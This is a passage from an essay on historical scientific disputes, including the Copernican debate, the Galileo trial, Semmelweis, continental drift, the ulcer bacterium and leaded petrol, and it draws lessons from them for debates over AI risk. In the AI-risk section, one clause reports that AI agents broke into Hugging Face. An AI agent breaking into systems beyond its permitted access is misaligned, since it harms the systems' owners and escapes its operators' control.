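In 1614 Johann Georg Locher and his teacher Christoph Scheiner, a Jesuit astronomer, made the argument without numbers, in a passage Graney quotes in *The Starry Universe of Johannes Kepler* (2019). They reasoned that stars have a visible size, but that on Copernicus's theory the Earth's orbit is too small to perceive against the distance of the stars, so the orbit must be smaller than the smallest star we can see. *Whence Tycho's Case against Copernicus?* (2023) records that Christiaan Huygens still described star size as Tycho's "principal argument" against Copernicus at the end of the century. It also suggests that Tycho took the idea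 from old debates about the first chapter of Genesis, most likely through Augustine. If so, the most scientific of the objections came partly from theology, though that doesn't affect whether it was sound.

The Copernicans had no good reply. Galileo pointed out in 1624 that stars look less than a tenth as wide through a telescope as Tycho had measured them. But a telescope also reveals much smaller shifts, and observers still saw none. A star with a disk ten arcseconds wide and a shift of less than ten arcseconds must still be wider than the Earth's orbit. Simon Marius, a German astronomer who studied Jupiter's moons at about the same time as Galileo, argued in 1614 that the disks of the stars supported Tycho.

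Some Copernicans, among them Johannes Kepler, simply accepted the giant stars, according to *The Vatican and the Fallibility of Science* (2024). Other Copernicans appealed to God. Christoph Rothmann answered Tycho's argument from measurement with a religious one, writing to him that a greater king needs a greater palace and asking how large a palace would suit the Creator.

The apparent widths of the stars were illusory. Light is a wave, and it spreads a little when it passes through a small opening such as the pupil of an eye or the front of a telescope, so a star that is practically a point looks like a small disk. Galileo, Marius and Riccioli all took this disk for the body of the star, as *Francesco Ingoli's essay to Galileo* (2012) explains. Huygens had a clue in 1659, when he wrote that stars look like points through a lens darkened with smoke, but George Airy gave the first full explanation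 of the disks in the 1830s. Tycho's geometry was right, but the widths he used were wrong for reasons no astronomer of his day knew.

### Riccioli's 126 arguments

The fullest contemporary account of the debate is the *Almagestum Novum* of 1651, a treatise of over 1,500 pages by the Italian Jesuit Giovanni Battista Riccioli. He lists 126 arguments about whether the Earth moves, 49 for and 77 against. Later writers mocked him for it, and in 1824 an encyclopaedia accused him of judging by the number of arguments rather than their weight. Graney, who summarises all 126 in English, shows that this is unfair. Riccioli rejected most of the arguments on both sides, some as silly. Only two of the 77 against Copernicus were religious, and he rejected both.

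He was also a careful experimenter. He wanted a pendulum that swung exactly once a second, so he had nine fellow Jesuits help him count its swings for 24 hours. They counted 87,998 swings instead of the 86,400 he wanted, so he lengthened the pendulum and had them count again. He then timed balls falling from the Asinelli tower in Bologna. A lead ball always landed before a wooden one, although Galileo had claimed they would land together.

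Riccioli thought two objections to Copernicus had no answer. One was star size, and the other concerned falling and flying bodies. Galileo had argued that no experiment on Earth could reveal its motion, just as butterflies in a ship's cabin fly the same way whether the ship is sailing or at rest. That holds for steady motion in a straight line, but the Earth turns. The top of a tower goes round a larger circle than its foot in the same 24 hours, so it moves east slightly faster. A ball dropped from the top keeps the extra speed and should land a little to the east. A cannonball fired north should drift east for a similar reason. Riccioli believed that the best gunners could put a shot down the muzzle of an enemy cannon and would have noticed such a drift.

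He was right about what is now called the Coriolis effect, but he underestimated how hard it would be to see. In 1679 Newton suggested to Robert Hooke that dropping a ball 20 or 30 yards might settle the matter. Hooke tried it without success. At the latitude of London, a ball that falls 30 yards lands only about two millimetres to the east, and a draught or a clumsy release can easily move it farther. Ferdinand Reich first detected the deflection convincingly in the 1830s.

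Galileo's main argument for the Earth's motion was wrong. He thought that the Earth's daily rotation adds to its motion round the Sun on one side and subtracts from it on the other, so that the seas speed up and slow down once a day and slosh in their basins. That would give one high tide a day, but the Mediterranean has two. Graney (2020), reviewing Mario Livio's book *Galileo and the Science Deniers* for the Vatican Observatory's website, reports that in 1616 Galileo attributed the discrepancy to the shape of the Mediterranean and claimed that the Atlantic tides at Lisbon fitted his theory. Richard White, an Englishman, told him in 1619 that they did not, but Galileo kept the theory in his *Dialogue* of 1632 and left out Lisbon.

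Riccioli called Tycho's system merely less absurd than the alternative and did not think he had proved it right. As a Jesuit writing after Galileo's condemnation, he could hardly have published the opposite conclusion, so his verdict alone is weak evidence of what he would have concluded if he had been free to choose. Tycho and Marius are better witnesses. Tycho died in 1601 and Marius published in 1614, so neither wrote under the Church's ban, and both rejected the Earth's motion on the evidence they had.

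### The decrees of 1616 and the sentence of 1633

In February 1615 a Dominican friar, Niccolò Lorini, complained about Galileo to the Inquisition in Rome. Two months later Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, a leading theologian, wrote in a letter that if there were "a true demonstration" that the Earth circles the Sun, theologians would have to say they had misunderstood Scripture. He doubted that anyone had such a demonstration, and he held that in case of doubt the traditional reading should stand.

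Galileo agreed that a proven physical fact takes precedence over a literal reading of the Bible. In *Science, Religion, and the Historiography of the Galileo Affair*, Finocchiaro (2001) argues that the disagreement was over claims that nobody had proved yet but somebody might. Galileo thought scholars should be free to defend and test such claims. He quoted another cardinal's remark that the Bible teaches "how one goes to heaven and not how heaven goes". The two men therefore disagreed mostly about what people may say while the evidence is incomplete.

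The Church acted in early 1616:

- On 24 February the Inquisition's consultants called the Copernican theory "foolish and absurd in philosophy". They also called the claim that the Sun stands still at the centre formally heretical.
- On 26 February Bellarmine reportedly warned Galileo that nobody could defend or hold the theory.
- On 5 March the Congregation of the Index, which censored books, declared the theory "false" and "altogether contrary to Holy Scripture". It banned Copernicus's book until someone corrected it, and published the corrections in 1620.

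"Philosophy" then included what we call science, and the consultants may well have had Tycho's objections in mind. In January a clergyman named Francesco Ingoli had sent Galileo an essay against Copernicus. An excerpt from Graney's book *Setting Aside All Authority* in Church Life Journal counts thirteen mathematical, five physical and four theological arguments in the essay, plus a separate discussion of star size. Ingoli told Galileo that he needed to answer only the weightier scientific arguments. Galileo later thought that the essay had influenced the ban, and Finocchiaro has argued that the Inquisition probably commissioned it. But the Congregation's public justification for the ban was Scripture. The most likely interpretation is that the scientific objections reassured officials that they did not have to reinterpret the Bible.

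Graney also credits Ingoli with guessing the answer to the star-size problem. Ingoli wrote that at such distances either the stars are enormous or they cannot "operate in these lower regions". Graney takes this as a hint that their apparent widths might mislead us. Galileo read it as a claim about the stars' influence on the Earth, which seems more natural, since Ingoli went on to compare it with the Sun's weaker effect in winter.

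The Inquisition tried Galileo in 1633, after he published the *Dialogue*, and found him guilty of "vehement suspicion of heresy". Finocchiaro explains that this phrase named a specific religious crime, less serious than formal heresy, so Galileo was convicted and not merely suspected. The judges described the heresy as holding that the Earth moves and that a person may defend an opinion as probable after the Church has declared it contrary to Scripture. The Church had never officially declared either view a heresy, so Finocchiaro regards the verdict as an abuse of power. The judges made Galileo renounce the theory and banned the *Dialogue*. He spent his last eight years under house arrest.

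Some scholars say that the Inquisition really punished Galileo for disobeying the order of 1616. Finocchiaro doubts this. The record of the strictest version of that order lacked Galileo's signature. He also weighed the arguments on both sides in the *Dialogue*, so the judges would have had to show that calling one side stronger amounts to defending it. Whatever the right legal description, the missing parallax and the giant stars justified disagreeing with Galileo but not imprisoning him.

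### When the evidence and the policy changed

The table gives the main dates after Riccioli. American Scientist supplies those for the Church's policy up to 1835.

| Year | Evidence | Church policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1687 | Newton publishes laws of motion and gravity that explain how the Earth can circle the Sun and that do not fit Tycho's system | |
| 1728 | James Bradley explains a yearly change in star positions by the Earth's speed combined with the speed of light | |
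| 1758 | | The Church drops its general ban on Copernican teaching |
| 1820 | | The Inquisition allows an astronomy textbook that treats the Earth's motion as fact |
| 1822 | | The Church permits Catholics in general to accept the Earth's motion |
| 1830s | Airy explains the disks of stars, and Reich detects the deflection of falling bodies | |
| 1835 | | The Church takes the books of Copernicus and Galileo off its list of forbidden books |
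| 1838 | Friedrich Bessel measures the parallax of a star | |
| 1851 | Léon Foucault's pendulum demonstrates the Earth's rotation | |
| 1979–1992 | | The Vatican re-examines the case, with an outcome that Finocchiaro calls "very disappointing" | 

The yearly shift that Bessel measured was under one arcsecond, less than a sixtieth of the arcminute in the calculation above. By then astronomers no longer needed it to decide whether the Earth moves. The historian Owen Gingerich, whom Graney cites, remarks that scientists did not celebrate in 1838 or 1851, because Newton had already persuaded them with one theory that explained the whole system. The change may have come even earlier. In 1674, before Newton published his theory, a growing majority of scientists already accepted Copernicus, although Hooke admitted that nobody had found "a certain manifestation" for either side. Kepler's elliptical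 orbits probably contributed, because they predicted the planets' positions much better than older tables did.

Astronomers generally accepted the Earth's motion well before they could answer Riccioli's two best objections. They seem to have judged that a theory which explained so much was worth believing despite a couple of stubborn anomalies. That was a good judgement, but a careful person in 1651 could still have judged otherwise.

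The dates also limit how far anyone can excuse the Church. In 1616 its officials could cite Tycho, the leading observational astronomer of the previous generation, but by 1750 they could cite hardly any leading astronomer. They still kept Galileo's book on the Church's list of banned books until nearly 150 years after Newton published the Principia. Anyone who compares a modern sceptic with "Galileo's opponents" should therefore say which opponents and in what year, because Tycho in 1588 and a censor in 1800 resisted the same idea for very different reasons.

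### What historians make of the affair

Finocchiaro wrote his 2001 article to correct the popular account, in which science fought religion and won. Many churchmen supported Galileo. The Carmelite friar Paolo Antonio Foscarini backed him in 1615, Pope Urban VIII was his friend and patron until 1632, and the archbishop of Siena looked after him following his conviction. Many of his scientific opponents disagreed with him about the science, as Scheiner did about sunspots. Finocchiaro sees a struggle between conservative and innovative attitudes that divided the Church, the scientists and sometimes a single person's mind. He is equally critical of the opposite story, in which faith and science were in harmony all along, because Galileo's judges plainly thought the two conflicted.

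Graney argues, more specifically, that the anti-Copernicans had the stronger scientific case for much of the period, and that historians have overlooked this. Several historians disagree with him about why Riccioli rejected a moving Earth. Edward Grant praised Riccioli's fairness but concluded that biblical and theological arguments were decisive for him. Alfredo Dinis, himself a Jesuit, wrote that Riccioli had no real arguments except the Bible and the Church's authority. J. L. Heilbron reports that Riccioli rested his case on faith, as "something that cannot err". Graney replies that Grant and Dinis do not mention star sizes, which is a serious omission. But we can't tell from a list of someone's arguments which one he would have given up last, so Graney and Grant could both be largely right.

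Rienk Vermij, a historian of science at the University of Oklahoma, questions how much star size mattered. Sanderson, in *Galileo backed Copernicus despite data*, quotes him as saying that it was one argument among many and that "it is not evident that this argument should be decisive". He agrees that Tycho's system was a serious rival. Hooke's remarks from 1674 fit this view. He called star size "a grand objection" that anti-Copernicans pressed loudly, yet he thought that parallax was the only argument of real consequence. (The two are connected, since without the missing parallax the stars need not be huge.)

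Much of this account depends on one scholar, Graney, who wrote the study of the 126 arguments, co-wrote the Scientific American article and has published several of the papers on star size. Vermij's one-sentence caution therefore matters more than its length might suggest. But the central facts do not depend on Graney's interpretation. Anyone can check the geometry, Riccioli's book survives, and the historian Albert Van Helden had already written that Tycho's "logic was impeccable".

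The usual mistake in telling this story is called Whig history. Herbert Butterfield popularised the term in his 1931 book *The Whig Interpretation of History*, which criticised historians who told England's past as steady progress towards the liberties of their own day. A Whig historian of science judges people by whether they agreed with what we now know, and treats those who didn't as stupid or dishonest. Scientific American's article on Copernicus illustrates the problem with a recent case. In 2011 researchers measured particles called neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light between CERN, near Geneva, and a laboratory in Italy. Almost all physicists said the measurement must be wrong, and it was. If somebody showed four centuries from now that neutrinos can travel faster than light after all, a Whig historian would call the physicists of 2011 closed-minded, although the discovery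 would not change how they had reasoned.

The correction can go wrong in a similar way. We now know that the star disks were a real optical effect and that the Earth's rotation does deflect cannonballs. Readers today may therefore give these two arguments more weight than most people did in 1651, when they competed with dozens of others about natural places and heavenly substances.

Mario Livio, an astrophysicist, has done the most in recent years to connect Galileo with science denial. In Scientific American's *How Galileo Battled the Science Deniers of His Time* (2020), he said Galileo's fight is relevant because "we are really facing rampant science denial on many fronts", and in his book he applies the lesson to climate change and creationism. He also rejects the Galileo gambit, saying that most people who speak against the mainstream are wrong and that Galileo was right "because he was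 right".

In his review, Graney objects that Livio treats people who accepted every telescopic discovery as deniers. He adds that the story of a lone hero silenced by a powerful institution is the standard plot of conspiracy theories, so retelling it probably encourages the denial Livio wants to fight. The first objection is well founded for people like Boscaglia and Marius, but less so for those who would not look through the telescope. The second is plausible, but Graney gives no evidence about how readers respond.

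Tess Doezema goes further in *You Are Not Galileo* (The New Atlantis, 2021). Admirers had compared Anthony Fauci, the public face of the US government's response to Covid-19, with Galileo. The foreword to a book by Judy Mikovits, who accused Fauci of conspiracy, compared her with Galileo too. Doezema concludes that the comparison explains neither of them, because it fits both. She also objects to the claim in Livio's book that Galileo was right "because the scientific evidence was on his side". She calls this "a rather tautological account of truth", and says it implies that the Church's punishment would have troubled us less if the people punished had thought the Earth stood still.

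She is a little hard on Livio on that last point. Graney quotes him as writing that no authority should punish opinions, "whether correct or incorrect", provided that they do not harm others or incite harm. But the proviso creates a problem, as Graney notices, because Urban VIII thought Galileo's ideas dangerous to humanity. Livio's rule would not have protected Galileo from a pope who judged the harm for himself.

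Doezema's best argument is that the comparison with Galileo fails where science matters most for politics, because the stakes were different. Whether the Earth moved made little difference to daily life in the seventeenth century, and nothing that Galileo or the Church believed could alter its orbit. With climate change, people have to decide what to do, and the science does not determine that choice.

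### Which parts of the story fit AI risk

Galileo defended a claim about the Earth's motion, later established, rather than a warning of danger. This difference affects how long it makes sense to wait for proof. Bellarmine could ask for a demonstration before changing his mind, and the delay harmed astronomers and their readers but did not change the facts in dispute. Nobody can demonstrate an extinction in advance, so a person who applies Bellarmine's standard to AI will reject the warning whether or not it is true. This does not mean that people should act on every unprovable warning. They need another standard for deciding when to act, and the dispute over the Earth's motion does not supply one.

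The two disputes are more alike in having informed opponents. Many AI researchers doubt the warnings, and calling them all deniers would be as unfair as calling Tycho one. But Riccioli published the widths of 21 stars and told readers how to repeat the measurements, while no AI-risk sceptic has a comparable measurement showing that a system more capable than people would stay under control. The people who warn of AI risk also lack a theory that explains as much as Newton's did.

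Galileo's punishment has no close counterpart so far in the debate over AI risk. Yoshua Bengio's warnings have not kept him from co-chairing an international scientific panel, and no court has ordered Jacob Coxon to withdraw his. Sceptics publish freely too. The Congregation of the Index banned books for what they claimed, whereas an AI safety rule restricts what a company may build or release. The rule may be unwise or too strict, but a developer who obeys it can still say so in public. People who compare regulators to the Inquisition overlook this difference. If a government or company punished people for stating their views on AI risk, whether alarmed or sceptical, the comparison with 1633 would be fair even if those views were wrong.

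A careful AI-risk sceptic today has more in common with Tycho than with Galileo's judges. Tycho's followers accepted the phases of Venus but denied that the Earth moves, just as the sceptic accepts that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face but denies that such systems will end in catastrophe. Tycho was wrong, largely because starlight spreads when it enters an eye or a telescope and because nobody yet had Newton's physics. To use his error against the sceptic, a critic would have to identify something similar that the sceptic has missed about AI.

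## Check the history: hand-washing, continental drift and ulcer bacteria

After Galileo, the scientists people cite most often as wrongly rejected are Ignaz Semmelweis, who found that doctors carried childbed fever on their hands; Alfred Wegener, who proposed that continents move; and Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who claimed that bacteria cause ulcers. Experts did resist all of them, and the popular explanation is prejudice. Science for the Public's *Resistance to New Ideas* claims that scientists at first rejected or ignored many great breakthroughs "mainly because of bias". Checking such a claim requires knowing what evidence existed at the time, what the objectors said, how long acceptance took and what settled the matter.

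### Semmelweis and childbed fever

Childbed fever is an infection that follows childbirth. In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, which admitted women on different days of the week. Medical students trained in the First Clinic and student midwives in the Second. The philosopher Carl Hempel, whose account made the case well known, reports that in 1846 the disease killed 11.4% of mothers in the First Clinic and 2.7% in the Second (Hempel 2010, an online copy).

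Semmelweis became an assistant in the First Clinic that July. In March 1847 a colleague, Jakob Kolletschka, died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as the dead mothers' bodies. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying "cadaverous particles" from the morgue to the ward. The midwives did no autopsies. In mid-May he made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution before entering the ward.

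Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated deaths in the First Clinic from his records:

| Period | Conditions | Deaths / women admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 – October 1846 | No chlorine washing | 2,117 / 18,793 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 – March 1847 | No washing, few autopsies | 75 / 1,523 | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | No washing, Semmelweis back in his post | 57 / 312 | 18.3% |
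| May 1847 | Washing begins in mid-month | 36 / 294 | 12.2% |
| June 1847 – February 1849 | Washing | 122 / 6,189 | 2.0% |

Deaths had already fallen in the winter of 1846–47, before hand-washing began, which was a difficulty for Semmelweis. He pointed out that another assistant, Breit, had held his post in those months and that Breit and his students rarely did autopsies. Deaths rose again when Semmelweis, who did many, came back. Stang and colleagues compare this to stopping a suspected drug and then giving it again to see whether the reaction returns. They also checked whether the clinic could have produced the later fall by sending dying women to other wards, where their deaths would not count towards its total. To do so in 1848, it would have had to transfer about 360 dying women, eight times the number of deaths it recorded.

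Semmelweis's critics did have some reason to be cautious. Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, argue that the main objection was that a fall in deaths after hand-washing began did not prove that hand-washing had caused it. The *Gazette médicale de Paris* wrote in 1850 that the cause might be "a completely different circumstance", since epidemics of childbed fever came and went unpredictably. Johann Klein, the professor in charge of the First Clinic, thought so too. In 1841 the clinic's monthly death rate had ranged from 0.74% to 22.55%.

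The first announcement made the evidence look worse than it was. In December 1847 Ferdinand von Hebra, a supporter, reported a fall from 18% to 2.45%, but he took the higher figure from April and May alone, leaving out the previous three months, when few women had died. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) adds that a printed error seems to have weakened the case further. Semmelweis's table lists 912 births for February 1847, almost certainly a misprint for 312. Correcting this raises the death rate for the five months before washing from 5.6% to 7.8%, compared with 3.04% for the rest of that year.

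By 1850 the objection was harder to defend. Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg, had reported in April 1849 that there were only 45 deaths in 1848, and the Paris editors had read his article. The clinic had lost at least 238 women in each of the years before, so a chance fluctuation lasting a year and a half was not very likely.

Death records suggest that Semmelweis's successor in Vienna, Carl Braun, kept up the hand-washing. This contradicts the popular legend that Semmelweis's colleagues drove him out, gave up the washing and let women die again, which K. Codell Carter, a philosopher who translated Semmelweis's book, has done much to correct. Jadraque and Carter (2017), in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant*, examined the records of Braun, who took over in 1849 and opposed Semmelweis bitterly. Over almost five years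 under Braun, the First Clinic had only 66 more deaths than it would have had at Semmelweis's average rate. In Braun's best twelve months 1.18% of the women died, slightly fewer than in Semmelweis's best year. Braun himself said that he enforced the washing strictly.

Braun rejected the claim that decaying organic matter was the *only* cause of childbed fever. He listed thirty possible causes. Infection from corpses was number 28, but he gave it nearly a third of his discussion. Semmelweis had come to define the disease as the absorption of decaying matter, so cases with any other cause no longer counted as childbed fever, which one critic called a verbal trick.

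Hospital politics also gave Klein a reason to get rid of Semmelweis, whatever the evidence was, because younger professors were using Semmelweis's results against Klein during the upheavals of 1848. Lynøe and colleagues are more critical of the successors, and report that the First Clinic's death rate reached 9.1% in 1854. Jadraque and Carter's figures stop in 1853, so both accounts can be right.

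The philosopher Dana Tulodziecki goes further than Carter. *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2013) argues that Semmelweis was not the excellent reasoner philosophers have taken him for, so the rejection of his views is no great puzzle. Kadar and Croft reply that she relies on a false account in which he twice announced a sole cause before settling on his final theory. They say he published no such earlier versions, and they seem to be right. But they also think readers saw a gap in his proof, which is close to her general point. Semmelweis saw the gap himself and tried to close it by infecting rabbits. Seven of the nine in the first series developed similar damage, but a second series gave unclear results.

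Some doctors accepted the evidence early. *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, a journal notice from 1852, called it "overwhelming". Semmelweis did not publish his own full account until 1861, and he died in 1865. General acceptance came about fifteen years later with the germ theory of disease, according to *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818-1865)*. Around that time Louis Pasteur grew streptococcus bacteria from the blood of a woman with the fever. Because bacteria multiply, this answered an objection from Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, who had doubted that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could kill anyone.

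### Wegener and the drifting continents

Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. Their coastlines fit together, and distant continents share fossils and rock formations. Traces of past climates also made sense if land had moved from one climate zone to another. An older theory explained the shared fossils by supposing that land between the continents had collapsed into the sea as the Earth cooled and shrank. That theory was already failing, because continents float on denser material and can't sink to become ocean floor, and because radioactivity heats the Earth from inside, which cast doubt on the supposed cooling.

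Scientists proposed several explanations for what moved the continents. The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, therefore rejects as false the usual textbook claim that geologists dismissed drift because Wegener could not explain the movement. Reginald Daly of Harvard suggested that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer. John Joly, an Irish geologist, thought that radioactive heat melts the layer beneath them from time to time. Arthur Holmes in Britain proposed that hot rock rises under the mid-ocean ridges, spreads sideways and sinks again, dragging the continents along. Most geologists now accept a version of Holmes's idea.

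But nobody could yet observe such currents, and earthquake waves travelled through the Earth's interior as if it were solid. Holmes answered that rock can be rigid under a sudden shock and still flow under slow pressure. He was right, but this showed only that the mechanism was possible.

Reaction in Europe was more favourable than in the United States, and Oreskes gives three reasons for the American hostility:

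- American geologists thought that a good scientist weighs several hypotheses against the observations. Wegener seemed to start with one grand theory and then look for support.
- Drift conflicted with their account of how mountains float. John Pratt had proposed that the rock under mountains is less dense, and George Airy (the astronomer who also explained the disks of stars) that the crust there is thicker. John Hayford and William Bowie used Pratt's version to predict the effects across the United States very precisely. Drifting continents would squeeze the crust and thicken it, which fitted Airy's version and not Pratt's.
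- They interpreted the past by the present. If a continent could once have lain in the tropics without having tropical animals, they would lose one of their main guides to past climates.

Oreskes concludes that geologists rejected continental drift because it conflicted with their earlier intellectual commitments, not because it lacked evidence. This contrast seems too sharp, because the commitment to Pratt's model was itself based on evidence. Geologists who preferred a precise, tested model to a sweeping new theory were not ignoring the data, though they were wrong to think that no other model could fit it.

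Some of the resistance was much less respectable. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that narrow land bridges had risen between the continents and later sunk. The only evidence for the bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain, yet they were widely accepted by the American geologists who had accused Wegener of putting theory before evidence. *American Intransigence* (2007) also disputes the view that the papers against Wegener at a well-known 1926 symposium justified rejecting every form of drift. Indifference to drift also had an innocent cause. According to NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, few North American geologists worked on the Southern Hemisphere, so drift solved problems they weren't studying.

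New evidence reopened the debate in the 1950s, when British physicists found from the magnetism of old rocks that either the continents or the magnetic poles had moved. Comparisons between India and Australia pointed to the continents. The sea floor then supplied a test:

1. Molten rock comes up at a mid-ocean ridge, and as it cools it records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field.
2. The new sea floor moves away from the ridge on both sides.
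3. The Earth's field reverses from time to time, so rock that forms later records the opposite direction.
4. If all this is right, the sea floor should have parallel stripes of alternating magnetism.

Lawrence Morley made this prediction in Canada, and Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews made it independently in Britain. The US Navy had paid for large surveys of the sea floor for military reasons, and by 1966 researchers had found the stripes in the data. Plate tectonics followed in 1967–68 and was the unifying theory of the earth sciences by the early 1970s. Acceptance therefore came more than fifty years after Wegener's proposal but only a few years after the decisive test.

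Yampolskiy cites the majority that rejected continental drift in the 1920s to show that scientific majorities can be wrong. Oreskes has used the later majority, which had accepted drift by about 1970, to defend the consensus on climate change. Physics Today's *Plate tectonics "holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change"* (2013) reports her view that the climate consensus formed in a similar way, by a "slow convergence of ideas and evidence".

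### Marshall, Warren and the ulcer bacterium

The case of *Helicobacter pylori* comes closest to the popular picture of lone heretics. In 1979 Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed corkscrew-shaped bacteria in samples from inflamed stomachs. Gastroenterologists believed that excess acid caused ulcers and that nothing could live in stomach acid, but the bacterium makes ammonia, which neutralises the acid around it. Upworthy Science's *He Poisoned Himself to Find a Cure for Stomach Ulcers* quotes Warren's collaborator Marshall as saying that, to gastroenterologists, a germ causing ulcers "was like saying the Earth is flat". Walter Peterson, a sceptic, told Good Morning America that Marshall called him and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia" and came across as a zealot.

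Kimball Atwood, an American physician, has argued against this version. In his view researchers took up the idea promptly and accepted it about as fast as the evidence allowed. The dates mostly support him:

- In 1983 Marshall presented the work at a workshop in Brussels, after an earlier meeting had turned him down. Many gastroenterologists scoffed, but microbiologists began research projects to look for the bacterium, according to *Delayed Gratification*.
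- In July 1984 Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacteria, an episode that the Lasker Foundation's *Gut Feeling* describes. He developed an inflamed stomach but no ulcer.
- In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health concluded that the infection plays an important part in ulcers and recommended antibiotics.

Ten years passed between Marshall's drink and the panel's advice. In the early studies, all the patients with duodenal ulcers carried the bacterium. But many healthy people carry it too, and bacteria might settle in tissue that is already damaged. Marshall's experiment on himself had only one subject and did not give him an ulcer. Trials that treated ulcer patients with antibiotics gave the convincing evidence, because most ulcers did not return once the bacteria were gone. Such trials take years because researchers have to wait to see whether the ulcers come back.

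The belief that no organism could survive in the stomach was a worse objection, because anyone with a microscope and a tissue sample could check it. But it is reasonable to give some weight to a claim's plausibility. A reader of Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* objected that doctors who insisted on plausibility three centuries ago would never have tried citrus fruit for scurvy. The post replies that observation was a main source of plausibility at the time. So a surprising observation can make an implausible claim plausible, as Warren's bacteria did for the microbiologists.

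### Barber's causes of resistance

In 1961 Bernard Barber, a sociologist at Columbia University, published *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* in the journal *Science*. He complained that scholars had studied religious and ideological resistance to discoveries but had neglected resistance by scientists. In an email, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (2004) traced his interest in the subject back at least to this paper and counted 173 citations of it. Barber described several causes of this resistance. The table gives examples from the disputes over Copernicus, childbed fever, continental drift and ulcers, and an assessment of whether each cause would make scientists resist false claims more than true ones.

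| Cause | Example | Does it track the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Theories that scientists already hold | Pratt's model of floating mountains | Often, if the theory has passed tests |
| Ideas about method | Demanding proof that washing caused the fall in deaths | Yes, if scientists apply the same standard to their own views |
| Religious beliefs | Scripture against a moving Earth | No |
| The discoverer's low standing | Semmelweis was only an assistant | Hardly |
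| Specialisation | Wegener was a meteorologist among geologists | Weakly, since outsiders make more elementary mistakes |
| Rival groups and schools | Klein and the younger professors | No |
| Seniority | Older scientists defending what they learned when young | No |

*Obstructions to new ideas*, a set of slides that begins from Barber's paper, proposes that established scientists are the main obstacle because their view of a field matures by about age thirty and leaves out later ideas. These cases give that idea little support. Daly, who defended drift more strongly than any other American, was nine years older than Wegener, and Braun was younger than Semmelweis, whom he opposed.

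Most of the disputes involved several of these causes at once, and one person could have both good and bad reasons. Klein had a grudge, but his question about cause and effect was fair. Marshall was apparently zealous, but he was right about the bacteria.

New evidence settled the factual disputes. Persistence helped when it produced evidence, as Marshall's did, but it rarely persuaded anyone by itself. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in the late 1950s and continued for years. He had not identified a bacterium or run a controlled trial, and he convinced few specialists. Persistence alone is therefore no reason to believe or dismiss the AI-risk warnings that the same people have made for decades.

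### The cost of waiting

People who warn of danger can fairly reply that patients died while doctors argued. Jadraque and Carter estimate that about 2,200 more women would have died in Braun's clinic between April 1849 and the end of 1853 if the death rate had returned to its 1846 level. They put that level at 13.7%. With the 11.4% that Hempel and Stang and colleagues give, the number would be nearer 1,800. Those women lived because Braun kept the hand-washing even though he rejected the theory behind it.

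Other hospitals were less careful. Sinclair (1909), in *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine*, quotes Levy as saying that his staff in Copenhagen took no precautions beyond ordinary cleanliness and very rarely used chlorine. They did few autopsies and tried not to examine women in labour on the day of an autopsy, so nobody can say how many deaths washing would have prevented there. But childbed fever was bad enough to threaten the hospital's existence. Levy's doubts about the theory were defensible in 1848, but they were a poor reason not to try washing hands in chlorine solution, which cost almost nothing and could have been dropped if it made no difference.

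The delay in accepting continental drift, by contrast, set geologists back decades but probably caused no deaths. How much proof people should demand before they act depends on what they stand to lose by waiting and by taking the precaution. Some proposals about AI, such as making companies report dangerous incidents, impose little burden and are easy to reverse, so a sceptic can support them as Braun supported washing. A long halt to AI development would impose a far greater burden, and the example of the maternity wards does not show that it would be justified.

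## Count both kinds of warning: wrongly ignored and mistaken

Warnings about dangerous products and technologies are closer precedents for AI risk than theories such as continental drift, because people had to decide what to do before they knew who was right. Some of these warnings were correct but ignored (missed warnings), while others were publicised or acted on and proved mistaken (false alarms). Someone who collects only one kind will misjudge how often sceptics are right.

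The best-known collection of missed warnings is *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that the editors asked the author of each case history when the first credible scientific warning came and what the authorities did about it. The agency acknowledges elsewhere in the first volume that most of these authors held strong views and had taken part in the events they described, so they knew their cases well but were not neutral.

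### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors (GM) wanted a fuel additive to stop its new engine from knocking, which happens when petrol ignites too early. Its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, found that tetraethyl lead worked. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, date the first warning to 1922, when the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets and threaten public health. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked the company whether it had considered this. Midgley replied that it had, very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

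The first evidence of harm came from the factories. In the autumn of 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within about a week, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more died at two other plants. A government study then reported that animal tests showed no danger to the public. GM had paid for the study, and the additive's manufacturer could edit it. Critics, including the Surgeon General, objected that the study had used too few animals for too short a time.

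He called a conference in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public or the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, the leading American authority on lead, said that a factory might control exposure but a whole country could not. The industry's representatives answered that the dead workers had been careless, that nobody had shown any harm to the public, and that the country needed the fuel. Emery Hayhurst, a state health official, argued that any poisonings would already have come to light in 27 months of public use. He was a paid consultant to the manufacturer, and a week earlier he had privately admitted that he shared some of the critics' concerns.

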